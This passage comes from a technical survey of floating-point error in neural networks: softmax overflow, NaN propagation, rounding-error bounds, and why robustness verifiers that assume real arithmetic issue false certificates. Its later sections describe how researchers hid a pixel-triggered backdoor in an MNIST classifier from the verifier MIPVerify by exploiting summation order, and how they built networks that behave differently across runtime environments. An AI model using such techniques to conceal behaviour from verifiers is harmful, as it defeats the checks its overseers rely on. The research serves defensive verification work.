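Kloberdanz and colleagues work through the scores (10, 100, 1000). The first exponential is about 22,026 and the other two overflow to infinity, so the sum is also infinite. The first probability is then 0 and the others are ∞/∞ = NaN. Very negative scores such as (−1000, −10000, −1000000) make every exponential underflow to 0, so all three results are 0/0.

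Subtracting the largest score m from every score before taking exponentials solves both problems. Over the reals, this doesn't change the result, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, exp(−m). In floating point, no exponent is above 0, so every exponential lies between 0 and 1. The largest score contributes exp(0) = 1, so the sum cannot be 0. The sum is also at most about n, which is far too small to overflow float32 for any realistic n. The two examples now give (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0).

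This argument assumes that the library's exponential returns exactly 1 at 0 and never exceeds 1 for negative inputs. It also assumes that m is finite, which masking can violate. Language models mask positions that should receive no attention, such as padding, by setting their scores to −∞. Since exp(−∞) = 0, a masked position normally gets no weight. But if a whole row is masked, m is also −∞, and subtracting it from each score gives −∞ − (−∞), which is NaN.

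A programmer can avoid this NaN by setting masked scores to −10,000 instead of −∞. All scores in a fully masked row are then equal, so the output is finite and sums to 1, but it is wrong because softmax divides the attention evenly among positions that should have received none. It is better to detect such rows, handle them separately, and specify what they should return.

During training, a single NaN can ruin the whole network. Kloberdanz and colleagues trained a network with the naive softmax to recognise handwritten digits, and after a couple of passes through the data its weights and loss had become NaN. In one example, the probability of a wrong class underflowed to 0. The derivative divides the class's label, also 0, by that probability, and 0/0 is NaN. The NaN entered the gradient, then the weights, and then every later output. The PyTorch and Keras libraries kept training after the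 NaN appeared.

### A procedure for proving finiteness

A proof that every result is finite starts with ranges for the inputs, and for the weights if training has not yet fixed them. The analysis propagates these ranges through the network as intervals, in topological order, and checks a condition at each operation.

| Operation | Condition to prove | Result if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| a/b | b cannot be 0, and the quotient stays in range | infinity or NaN |
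| ln(a) | a > 0 | −∞ at 0, NaN below 0 |
| √a | a ≥ 0 | NaN |
| exp(a) | a is at most about 88.7 in float32 | infinity |
| a + b, a − b, a × b | the result stays in range | infinity |

If all the inputs are finite and every condition holds, each node receives finite values and returns a finite value, so the output is finite. This also establishes the finiteness that George and colleagues require in FloatLib's theorems. The intervals must contain the rounded results that the floating-point program computes. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) defines interval analysis this way and adds an element that stands for all floating-point values, including NaN, the undefined value. If an analysis reaches this element, it cannot rule out a NaN.

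*Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a real program with two inputs and two classes. Inputs, weights and biases lie between −10 and 10, so the matrix product lies in [−200, 200], and adding the bias gives [−210, 210]. Softmax turns these values into probabilities p in [0, 1], so 1 − p also lies in [0, 1]. The program takes the logarithm of both p and 1 − p. Both intervals contain 0, where the logarithm is undefined, so the analysis reports two possible defects.

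A warning of this kind may be false, so the tool RANUM searches for values that trigger the failure. Here it found weights and an input that produce scores of 100.9 and −100.9. In float32, softmax then returns exactly 1 and 0, and each logarithm receives a 0. Over the real numbers, softmax never reaches 0 or 1, so a proof that assumed real arithmetic would have shown that both logarithms are always defined.

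RANUM repairs a defect by limiting the range of a value. For this program, its suggested repairs are to restrict the inputs to [−1, 1] or to replace anything below 10^−38 with 10^−38 before the logarithm. Either repair can fail in float32. With inputs of 1 and weights and biases of ±10, the scores can still be 30 and −30. The first probability, p, then rounds to 1, so 1 − p is still 0. The limit of 10^−38 does prevent log(0), but it is subnormal in float32, so hardware that replaces subnormals with zero would undo the repair.

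A repair that prevents a NaN can also produce a wrong answer. PyTorch's cosine similarity raises very small vector lengths to 10^−8 to avoid dividing by zero. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the true length was about 9.2 × 10^−9. The function returned 0.840 instead of 0.910, and a loss computed from it was 0.160 instead of 0.090.

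### False alarms and missed errors

Interval arithmetic can cause false alarms because its bounds are loose. *Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that builds rectangles and divides by their areas. A rectangle's left edge is c − o and its right edge is c + o, where the centre c lies in [−1, 1] and the offset o in [1, 2]. The width is 2o, so it is at least 2. But interval arithmetic puts the left edge in [−3, 0] and the right edge in [0, 3], which puts the width in [0, 6]. Because that range includes zero, the analysis reports a division by zero that cannot happen.

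Their tool, DEBAR, avoids this by recording each edge as a linear expression in c and o. Subtracting the expressions cancels c and leaves 2o. On 48 real architectures, DEBAR gave 529 warnings, and 299 of them were correct. It also groups tensor entries that go through the same operations, because analyses that tracked every entry separately ran out of time on 33 architectures.

The cancellation that removes the false alarm is valid over the reals, but not always in float32. If c = 1 and o = 2^−30, both c − o and c + o round to 1, so the computed width is 0. An analysis that replaces the width with 2o would compute a positive width and miss the division by zero. The analysis has to add a rounding error to each expression to be sound for the program.

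### What the bug detectors have found

Numerical failures are common enough to justify this work. Kloberdanz and colleagues examined 252 changes to PyTorch and TensorFlow that concerned numerical stability. Overflow accounted for 47% and loss of precision for 34%. The most common remedy, used in a quarter of cases, was to rewrite a formula, as with softmax.

On a benchmark of 63 programs with 79 known defects, RANUM detected all 79 and DEBAR detected 48. The defects that DEBAR missed were in PyTorch programs whose graphs it could not process, so the gap reflects coverage more than precision. Li and colleagues found the original repositories for 53 of the defects and judged that 13 of these needed no repair, for example because the project used fixed weights that never triggered the failure.

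Newer tools also look for wrong finite results. Sharmin and colleagues collected 61 numerically unstable functions and tested which inputs make each one fail. They used the results to train a small classifier for each function, which predicts whether to raise or lower the function's inputs to cause a failure. Their tool then uses derivatives to work out how to change the program's own inputs to match. It found all 79 benchmark defects and 13 new ones in 15 real programs, though developers had confirmed only one of the new ones. In one case, a numerical error changed a brain-scan classifier's answer from "tumor" to "no tumor".

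Graphics processors make such failures harder to notice because, unlike ordinary processors, they have no status flags that record an overflow or invalid operation. Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection*, studied 397 numerical bugs in graphics-processor code and found that 179 produced wrong results rather than error messages or slow execution. Their tool reported 226 bugs in four libraries, and developers confirmed 60 of them.

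Counts from different tools are hard to compare. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025) reports 175 "NaN and inconsistency" bugs, compared with 36 for the best earlier tool it tested. But some of these came from dropout, an operation that deliberately sets randomly chosen values to zero, so they are not all arithmetic errors.

### Proving that the computation stops

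A feed-forward network halts as long as each of its operations does, but loops around or inside a network need their own proof.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it picks a special end marker, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that it ever will. If its scores become NaN, the first argmax program described above picks token 0 at every step, so the loop never ends unless token 0 is the end marker. A cap on the length makes it easy to prove that the loop halts, because the number of tokens still allowed falls by one at each step. Even with a cap, the text may be useless or stop mid-sentence.

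It is harder to prove that a network returns a usable number when it computes its output with an adaptive solver, which solves a differential equation in small time steps. The solver estimates the error of each step, and if the error exceeds a tolerance, it halves the step and tries again. If the estimate is NaN, the test "error ≤ tolerance" fails every time and the solver retries forever. Tiny steps can also stall the solver because adding them may not change the time. In float32, for example, adding 2^−25 to 1 gives 1.

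A minimum step size makes termination provable. Suppose the solver runs from time 0 to time 1, using steps that are powers of two between 2^−10 and 1 inclusive, and reports failure if it rejects the smallest step. It can accept at most 1,024 steps, with at most ten rejections before each, so it stops after at most 11,264 attempts. All these times and step sizes are exact in float32, so the bound also holds for the float32 program. The solver is also total if its return type includes the failure report, but callers must not treat that report as a solution.

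## Bounding the rounding error of a network

After proving that every result is finite, we can bound the error in those results. A deviation bound is a proved limit on how far the specified network's output can be from the real-arithmetic network's output. To derive it, we bound the error of a single operation, then of a weighted sum, and then follow the error through the layers.

### From one operation to a weighted sum

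The standard model, which gives each basic operation a relative error ε of at most u, does not cover results that overflow or are subnormal. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a version that also covers subnormal results:

fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + ε) + η,

where |η| is at most half the smallest positive number in the format. Addition and subtraction do not need η, because a sum in the subnormal range is always representable. Multiplication does. In float16, 2^−13 × 2^−13 = 2^−26 rounds to 0, so a sum of 4,096 such products returns 0 instead of 2^−14. For hardware that replaces subnormals with zero, only the constants in the absolute terms change.

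Without underflow, a program that computes x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ from left to right returns

((x₁y₁(1 + ε₁) + x₂y₂(1 + ε₂))(1 + ε₃) + x₃y₃(1 + ε₄))(1 + ε₅).

Multiplying this out shows that x₁y₁ picks up three factors of the form 1 + ε, one from its own multiplication and one from each addition. In a sum of n products, no product picks up more than n such factors. Their combined effect lies between (1 − u)^n, which is at least 1 − nu, and (1 + u)^n, which is at most 1/(1 − nu) if nu < 1. The combined factor is therefore 1 + θ, with |θ| ≤ nu/(1 − nu). Numerical analysts write this limit as γₙ. Adding up the terms gives the dot-product bound:

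|computed − exact| ≤ γₙ (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|).

The bound depends on the sizes of the terms, not on the size of the total. If 4,096 terms of size 1 have mixed signs and add up to 64, the relative error of the total can be as large as 64γₙ.

### A sum of 4,096 terms

For n = 4,096, nu is 2^−12 in float32, 2 in float16 and 16 in bfloat16. The formula for γₙ requires nu < 1, so it does not apply to the two 16-bit formats. Murray uses (1 + u)^n − 1 directly, which is valid for every n. The table gives the value of this expression and the result of adding 4,096 ones from left to right.

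| Accumulator | nu | (1 + u)^n − 1 | Computed sum of 4,096 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 2^−12 | 0.00024 | 4,096 |
| float16 | 2 | 6.4 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8.6 million | 256 |

A program that always returned 0 would have an error of at most |x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|, so a bound with a coefficient of 1 or more is useless. The last column shows that the 16-bit errors can actually be large. The totals get stuck at 2,048 and 256 for the same reason as the earlier bfloat16 sum. Sums can also get stuck while nu is still small. *A framework for trackable and modular rounding error analysis* (2026) gives the example of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which stops growing in float32 after about 2^21 terms, when nu is only 1/8.

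Accumulating in float32 restores a useful bound. The product of two float16 numbers has at most 22 significant bits, and the product of two bfloat16 numbers at most 16, so float32 can hold either product exactly if it is in range. Only the additions round, and the coefficient is again about 2^−12. Storing the total in bfloat16 adds one relative error of up to 2^−8 per sum.

If the program also rounds its weights and inputs to the low-precision format, that adds another error. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes it as a separate term of about 2u for each product, with u taken from the low-precision format. For bfloat16 this term is 2^−7, or 32 times the bound for float32 accumulation. The rounding of the weights counts as error only if the real-arithmetic network uses the original weights rather than the stored ones.

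A different order of addition can also restore a useful bound. If the program adds neighbouring products in pairs, then adds the pairs in pairs, and so on, each product passes through only 12 additions. The multiplication contributes one more rounding error, so the coefficient is γ₁₃, which is about 0.006 in float16 and 0.05 in bfloat16, even without a wider accumulator.

### Two layers and beyond

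Let ‖x‖ be the largest absolute value in a vector x, and ‖W‖ the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of a matrix W. Then no entry of Wx exceeds ‖W‖‖x‖ in absolute value. Consider two layers without biases, each with n inputs and a ReLU. The first layer's output differs from its exact value by at most D₁ = γₙ‖W₁‖‖x‖. This follows from the dot-product bound, because ReLU adds no rounding error and never moves two numbers further apart.

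The second layer multiplies the incoming deviation by up to ‖W₂‖. It also makes new rounding errors of up to γₙ‖W₂‖ times the size of its input, which is at most ‖W₁‖‖x‖ + D₁. Adding the two contributions gives

D₂ ≤ (2γₙ + γₙ²) ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ‖x‖.

Suppose γₙ is 2^−12, the inputs are at most 1 and both norms are 10. The bound is then about 0.0024 after one layer, 0.049 after two and 24 million after ten. If both norms were 1, the bound after ten layers would be only about 0.0024. Using norms allows for the worst possible alignment of weights and errors in every layer, which an actual network is unlikely to come near.

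Murray proves a similar recurrence in Rocq, using the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The theorem covers every input within a given distance of a chosen one. The error model assumes finite results, so the proof has to alternate between checking for overflow and bounding deviation. The deviation bound for one layer goes into the overflow check for the next, and that check justifies the next deviation bound. In float16, the accumulated bound grows too large to be useful on Murray's test networks.

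Measurement can tighten the bound for a single known input. Murray runs the network in both float32 and float64, measures the difference between the results, and adds the worst-case bound for the float64 run. The sum is a proved bound on the float32 run's rounding error, and it is usually much smaller than the worst-case float32 bound.

### Forward and backward error

The deviations above are forward errors, or errors in the output. The backward error is the smallest relative change to the weights and inputs that would make the computed output exactly right. The dot-product derivation gives such a change, since multiplying xᵢyᵢ by 1 + θ has the same effect as multiplying the weight by 1 + θ.

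To first order, the forward error is at most the backward error times the condition number, which measures how sensitive the exact result is to small changes. For example, float32 returns 0 instead of 1 for (2^24 + 1) − 2^24. This would be the exact answer if the first 2^24 were smaller by one part in 2^24, so the backward error is tiny. But the forward error is 100%, because the condition number is about 2^25.

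*Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to networks with any number of layers. It shows that the computed output is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights. In a layer with n inputs, the relative change to each weight is at most γₖ, with k = n + ℓ/κ, where ℓu bounds the relative error in computing the activation function φ, and κ = |zφ′(z)/φ(z)| is the condition number of φ at its input z.

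The backward bound stops being useful where κ is close to 0. In float32, tanh(10) rounds to 1. The forward error is only about 4 × 10^−9, but tanh never reaches 1 on the real numbers, so no change to the weights can produce that output exactly. Beuzeville and colleagues argue that κ = 0 should not be a problem, because the function is then constant and evaluating it introduces no rounding errors. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro, 2026) points out that GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, can have κ = 0 without being constant. At its minimum, near z = −0.752, GELU has slope 0 but a value of about −0.170, so the backward bound is infinite.

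### Bounds that grow with the square root of n

Worst-case bounds allow for all the rounding errors adding up in the same direction. If each error has mean zero regardless of the earlier errors, the errors partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. Beuzeville and colleagues use a theorem that replaces n·u with roughly λ√n·u, where λ sets the confidence level. For a single dot product, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2n·exp(−λ²/2). With n = 4,096 and λ = 6, the float16 coefficient falls from 6.4 to 0.21, and the bound holds with probability above 99.98%.

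They also derive a bound for networks whose weights are independent with mean zero. The dot-product part of this bound does not grow with n and is roughly 2.5u for normally distributed weights.

They compared these bounds with measured errors on two networks that classify pictures of clothing with about 90% accuracy. They ran the networks in float32 on ten test images at each stage of training and used double precision as the reference. The √n bounds followed the behaviour of the errors but overestimated their size, while the bound for mean-zero weights was much closer. The convolutional network had about a tenth of the fully connected network's backward error but a similar forward error, which implies that its condition number was about ten times as large.

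These experiments support the √n bounds as descriptions of typical error, but not as guarantees. Beuzeville and colleagues set λ = 1 in the plots, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that setting because its lower bound on the probability, 1 − 2exp(−1/2), is negative even for a single chain of roundings.

The assumption of random errors can also be false under round-to-nearest, where the inputs completely determine the errors. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) describes the assumption of independent, mean-zero errors as "useful (if not always realistic)". It fails for the sum of 4,096 ones in float16. The total stops at 2,048 because every later addition rounds down by exactly 1, so the errors never cancel. The result is wrong by 50%, far outside the 21% bound that supposedly holds with probability above 99.98%. An adversary who can choose the inputs can look for such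 cases, and a proof about every input in a region has to cover them.

Stochastic rounding makes the assumption true by design, because it rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average error zero. *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* (2022) notes that this raises the limit on each error from u to 2u. An adversary who chooses the inputs without knowing the random bits cannot reliably make the errors align.

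Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro calculated the bounds for the longest weighted sums, of 3,072 terms each, in the small language model DistilGPT-2. At float16's precision, the worst-case coefficient for round-to-nearest is 3.48, while the coefficient for stochastic rounding is 0.242 with 95% confidence.

### What exp, tanh and other functions add

The standard model covers only the basic operations. A library's exponential or tanh may have an error of several u, so each implementation needs its own constant ℓ. Beuzeville and colleagues found experimentally that ℓ = 2 for tanh in their setup, but did not prove it. Murray's theorem excludes smooth activation functions, while Budzinskiy and colleagues assume that exponentials and square roots are correctly rounded. To apply either result to a network with an ordinary library exponential, one must first add a proved error bound for that function.

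An exponential also magnifies errors already in its input. Since exp(x + d) = exp(x) × exp(d), an absolute error d in the input becomes a relative error of about d in the output. In bfloat16, numbers near 20 are 1/8 apart, so rounding a score can shift it by 1/16 and change its exponential by about 6%. Budzinskiy and colleagues prove that subtracting the largest score in softmax, the usual protection against overflow, increases sensitivity to small errors by at most a factor of four.

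The limit (1 + u)^n − 1 can be slightly too small when a division has rounding errors in its denominator, as in 1/(a + b). *A framework for trackable and modular rounding error analysis* shows that the tight limit for 1/(a + b) is (1 − u)^−2 − 1. The older γₙ covers this case as long as nu < 1.

### Bounds with machine-checked evidence

Long derivations with many small terms are easy to get wrong by hand. Gappa, VCFloat2 and LAProof give error bounds that a proof assistant can check. The entries for Gappa and VCFloat2 are based on a comparison in George and colleagues' work on FloatLib, and the entry for LAProof is based on Murray.

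| Tool | What it accepts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gappa | Expressions made of exact and rounded operations | A proof certificate generated by interval and error analysis |
| VCFloat2 | Expressions with user-defined formats and operations | Error bounds for use in Coq proofs, including proofs about C programs |
| LAProof | Dot products and other linear algebra, with round-to-nearest | General theorems in Rocq |

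Gappa and VCFloat2 analyse expressions written out in full, so for a dot product of 4,096 terms they have to process 8,191 operations. A theorem in LAProof treats the vector length as a variable, so one proof covers every length. This suggests using Gappa or VCFloat2 for short pieces of code, such as an approximation of exp, and LAProof for the large matrix products.

Murray's recurrence builds on LAProof and covers any number of layers. LAProof fixes a left-to-right order of addition, although the underlying bound holds for every order. A separate, unverified Python program computes the bounds for a given network, so confidence in a particular bound depends on that program as well as on the theorem.

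### Transformers: predicted and measured error

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a vector for each token and passes it through alternating attention and feed-forward blocks. Each block adds its output to the vector. Budzinskiy and colleagues bound the error with a recurrence like the one for two layers: each block amplifies the existing error and adds new rounding error. They use separate precisions for matrix inputs, accumulation, nonlinear functions and the stored vectors, and they ignore overflow.

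The bound depends heavily on the length of the vectors. Each block first normalises its input, dividing the vector by its length, so an error of a given size matters less in a longer vector. The bound grows exponentially with depth if the vectors do not grow from block to block, but only polynomially if their length grows in proportion to depth.

Within attention, *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) separates the sensitivity of softmax, the error in the scores, and the amplification by the values that attention averages. The worst-case bound of Budzinskiy and colleagues also grows with the length of the text, because softmax sums one exponential per position. However, trained models usually concentrate attention on a few positions. Most of the other terms are too small to change the running total, so the sum can be effectively much shorter.

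Budzinskiy and colleagues tested their analysis on GPT-2 XL in float32, using a float64 version as the reference and 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens. With random weights, the error grew more slowly than exponentially, as predicted, and more slowly than the bound. With trained weights, it grew exponentially at a slow rate, although the theory predicted polynomial growth. They suggest this is because the size of the trained weights varies with depth, whereas the simplified analysis assumes identical blocks. They call the worst-case bound "practically vacuous" because the weight norms were so large.

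The analysis was more accurate in its prediction that scaling up the matrices that produce each block's output should leave the relative error unchanged, unless the vectors start to grow in a different way. This held for the random network. In the trained network, the growth pattern changed when the scale factor was between 2 and 5, and the error stopped scaling in proportion until the new pattern had settled.

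Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro measured how rounding affects predictions instead of the vectors. They reduced the precision of DistilGPT-2's feed-forward blocks to 6 bits and recorded perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Perplexity rose to 2.21 times its full-precision value with round-to-nearest, but only to 1.15 times with stochastic rounding. Round-to-nearest did better in the final layer, which computes the score for each possible next token, because stochastic rounding adds random differences between the scores and makes the predictions worse on average. The experiment shows that the best rounding rule depends on the layer, but it does not directly test the bound for a single sum.

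All these analyses cover inference, where the weights are fixed. Training involves another long sum, because each step adds a small update to every weight. In bfloat16, adding 2^−9 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, no matter how often the program repeats the update. Stochastic rounding raises the weight to the next value, 1 + 2^−7, with probability 1/4, so the average change is correct. According to Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro, NVIDIA's recipe for training with 4-bit numbers uses stochastic rounding when it converts gradients. This removes a systematic bias from each conversion but does not bound how far the final weights are from those exact arithmetic would have produced.

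## Where proofs over real numbers fail on deployed networks

Rounding error matters for robustness when it can change which class has the highest score. Suppose a network gives a picture a dog score of 7 and a cat score of 4, so the margin between them is 3. To prove robustness, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over all pictures within the stated distance. If this bound is positive for every other class, the network answers "dog" for all these pictures, and the verifier issues a certificate.

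The usual certificate rests on an unstated assumption that the network computes in real arithmetic. If each of the deployed network's scores can be wrong by up to D, the margin between two scores can be wrong by up to 2D, so the certificate is guaranteed to hold for the deployed network only if its lower bound on the margin is greater than 2D. With D = 10^−5, a lower bound of 0.5 is easily large enough, but 10^−6 is too small.

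Most verifiers never compute D. Murray lists several of the best-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NNV, that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, also describe a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of verifiers and their practical implementation. Exploiting this gap requires either an input with a margin close to zero, which researchers have found, or a network with very large rounding errors, which they have built.

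### Theoretical and practical soundness

Verifiers also use floating-point arithmetic, so their own bounds can be wrong. Murray describes work by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), who showed that rounding inside a certifier made some certified distances too large, and then found adversarial examples within those distances. Rounding the bounds outwards prevents such mistakes, but the bounds can still be wrong for the deployed network.

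Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, even though it computes them in floating point, and practically sound if its bounds contain the floating-point output produced in an environment that may vary from run to run.

The earlier sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals exactly 1 over the real numbers, but evaluating it from left to right in float32 gives 0. The table shows the intervals a verifier would compute for this sum in four ways.

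| How the verifier computes its interval | Interval | Contains the exact value, 1? | Contains the program's result, 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32, left to right, endpoints rounded to nearest | [0, 0] | no | yes |
| float32, left to right, endpoints rounded outwards | [0, 2] | yes | yes |
| float32, large terms first, endpoints rounded outwards | [1, 1] | yes | no |
| float64, left to right, endpoints rounded outwards | [1, 1] | yes | no |

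The interval in the first row is correct for the program but not for the real-arithmetic network. The intervals in the last two rows are correct for the real-arithmetic network but not for the program, so both would support a certificate that the output is at least 1/2, which is false for the program. In the last row, the mistake comes from the verifier's extra precision. Float64 can represent every intermediate result exactly, so the verifier's interval does not widen to allow for the program's float32 rounding error.

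### The first counterexamples

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for inputs with very small margins. They used MIPVerify, which turns a robustness question into a mixed-integer program and passes it to a separate solver. MIPVerify is complete, meaning that it can in principle decide every case, so it is useful for finding images that are only just robust.

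They trained one network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and chose 32 certified test pictures for each. They dimmed each picture until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Such a picture must exist if the network is continuous, because the worst-case margin passes through every small positive value as the picture goes from robust to not robust. They then used MIPVerify to find the picture within the certified distance that had the smallest margin. Finally, they made small random changes to that picture, at most 2 × 10^−7 per pixel at a time, and kept those that lowered the margin in the running network.

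The running network used one of five implementations of convolution, the sliding weighted sum in image networks. All five came with PyTorch, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. In 82 of the 320 combinations of picture and implementation, the search found a picture inside the certified region that the network misclassified. Winograd convolution, which is fast but less accurate, accounted for 32 of these. In 18 cases no search was needed, because the implementation already misclassified the picture that the verifier had supplied.

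These results refute the certificates, but they do not show how many were also false over the real numbers. MIPVerify's solver also rounds, and the experiment does not separate the solver's rounding errors from the network's. The 238 failures offer little reassurance, since Jia and Rinard attribute them partly to the verifier running out of time before it found a sufficiently borderline picture.

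CROWN, a less precise verifier that uses bound propagation, did better on the same pictures. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures but none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds were loose enough to leave some room for rounding error, though nobody had designed them to do so. This protection disappeared when Jia and Rinard also chose the weights. They built a small network that CROWN certified and found misclassified inputs for each of the five implementations. CROWN merges consecutive layers into one matrix when it can prove that the ReLUs between them never output zero. The merged layer is equivalent to the original layers over the reals, but it rounds differently.

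Jia and Rinard reject leaving some slack as a fix, such as verifying robustness at a distance of 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the slack exceeds the error. They also consider giving the verifier exact rational arithmetic. This would remove the solver's errors, but its certificates would apply only to a network that also computed exactly, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered one. Widening the verifier's bounds to cover the network's rounding can work, but the right amount depends on the implementation, so switching to Winograd convolution or bfloat16 can invalidate the result. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest stating which implementations a sound verifier's results cover.

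### A backdoor that the verifier missed

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed a network on which rounding has a large effect. They added a backdoor to an existing MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST picture, so ordinary testing never triggers it.

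They then ran MIPVerify, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1, which is enough to trigger the backdoor from any picture. MIPVerify should therefore have found a misclassified picture near every test picture, an adversarial error of 100%. It reported 4.38%, the same as for the classifier without the backdoor.

The backdoor depends on a sum like the one in the table, of a very large number, its negative and 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the correct answer, 1. Both the network and the solver used double precision, but the solver effectively combined the terms in another order and lost the 1, so it concluded that the backdoor could never switch on. In this case the deployed network agreed with the real-arithmetic one, and the verifier was wrong about both. A theoretically sound verifier would not have made this mistake, because the error came from the verifier's own arithmetic.

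Zombori and colleagues found that a simpler version of the network fooled MIPVerify at all 8,500 parameter settings with each of the three solvers they tried. Its large weights were conspicuous, but the researchers showed that an attacker can make them less obvious. They also doubted that giving the verifier higher precision would help in the long run, because an attacker could then design a network around a rounding error that the network makes and the verifier does not.

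Zombori and colleagues defend against their own backdoor by randomly changing every weight by a tiny relative amount, such as one part in a billion. This left the original classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. After the change, the two large terms in the backdoor no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder is so much larger than 1 that losing the 1 no longer matters. About half the time, the remainder's sign switches the backdoor off for good. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but the verifier can detect it, as it did for 98.3% of test pictures in one such network. Because the change may remove the backdoor instead of exposing it, Zombori and colleagues suggest approving the altered network rather than the submitted one.

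They offer this defence only against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible. They argue that a verifier has to model the number format and the order of operations to give a reliable result. If the order can vary, the result must hold for every possible grouping and ordering.

### Why an unknown order defeats interval bounds

In 2025, two of the researchers behind the backdoor, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, worked with Szász to examine whether a theoretically sound verifier with no errors of its own can be trusted about a deployed network.

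Szász and colleagues count the precision and order of the floating-point operations as part of a network's environment. If the environment is unpredictable, the same input can produce different outputs. For example, the sum in the table can be either 0 or 1 in float32 if any order is allowed. Practically sound bounds must contain every possible output for every input in the region.

They prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier knows and follows the program's reduction order. This is because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers: if a ≤ b, then a rounded is at most b rounded. Suppose the verifier's intervals for two values contain the values the program computed. Then the sum of the lower endpoints, rounded down, is at most the program's rounded sum, and the sum of the upper endpoints, rounded up, is at least that sum. Multiplication works similarly. Repeating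 the argument for each operation, from the inputs to the scores, shows that the final intervals contain the program's scores. The argument holds only if the verifier also uses the same number format as the program.

If the order is unknown, interval bounds are not practically sound in general. The third row of the table is a counterexample, since a verifier that adds the large terms first gets [1, 1] and misses the 0. The verifier could in theory try every order and combine the intervals, but the number of orders grows too quickly. Even if swapping the two numbers in an addition does not count as a new order, there are 3 ways to add three numbers, 15 ways to add four and 34,459,425 ways to add ten, and the weighted sums in a network can have thousands of terms. Finding the order that gives the most extreme result would be enough, but Szász and colleagues conjecture that this is also computationally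 hard.

A verifier can avoid the search by accepting looser bounds. The dot-product error bound holds for every order, provided the precision is known and the program actually adds the individual terms. For the sum in the table, it allows an error of slightly more than 4, giving an interval of about [−3, 5]. This interval contains both 0 and 1, so it is safe for every order, but it is too wide to prove even that the output is not negative.

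### The same weights in two environments

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the environment they run in, some through the precision of the arithmetic and others through the order of additions. With the same weights, test accuracy was 98.11% in one environment and 0.11% in another. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so the second environment switched the network to a different behaviour rather than just adding noise to its answers.

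Each of the ten verifier configurations tested on such networks was unsound on at least one test, meaning that it accepted a false claim about the deployed network. These failures differ from the one in the backdoor experiment because a verifier here can be entirely right about the real-arithmetic network and still issue a certificate that is false in the environment where the network runs.

All these networks were built to fail, so the experiment does not show how often this happens by accident. In ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances far too small to matter in practice, and had to alter the weights to produce any at standard distances. A developer who trains a network and certifies it with a wide margin probably has a correct certificate, even though the proof does not cover the program.

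Someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier is in a much worse position. Zombori and colleagues point out that a certification authority may examine a network's structure and weights while the supplier still controls how it runs. The authority's own tests offer no protection if they run in the environment where accuracy is 98.11%.

Szász and colleagues do not offer a sound verifier for unpredictable environments, and argue that practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness. They say a fixed, known environment helps, because the result about known summation orders then applies. The certificate would have to name that environment, and a library update that changed the order of a sum would require verifying the network again.

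### The implementation gap

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe this as one case of a more general problem, which they call the implementation gap. The verifier proves a property of an exported ONNX file, and there is no translation from the file back to the original program. Yet in most publications on verification, researchers implicitly assume that the guarantee extends to that program.

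The file also has no precise meaning of its own, because ONNX lacks a formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation defines convolution in a single sentence, without a formula, and refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch for several other operators. The runtime determines how sums are grouped, and it may also select among several convolution algorithms or fuse a convolution with the normalisation after it.

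The gap between real and floating-point arithmetic can produce false alarms as well as false certificates. A verifier may find a counterexample over the reals that the floating-point network classifies correctly, which has happened on some VNN-COMP benchmarks. False alarms are easier to catch because anyone can run the network on the supposed counterexample, whereas a false certificate covers more inputs than anyone can test.

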